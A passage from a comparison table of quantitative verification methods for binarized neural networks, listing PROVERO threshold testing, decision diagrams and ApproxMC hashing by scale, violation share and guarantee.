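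| Threshold test (PROVERO) | any, and networks with millions of units | share well above the margin η | "yes" or "no" to a threshold, with probability 1 − δ |
| Decision diagrams | a few flips around an image, or all inputs up to about 36 bits | any, including none | exact |
| Hashing (ApproxMC) | up to 2^96 inputs in published tests | any in principle, but little tested on BNNs below 0.1% | within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability 1 − δ, and exact for small counts |
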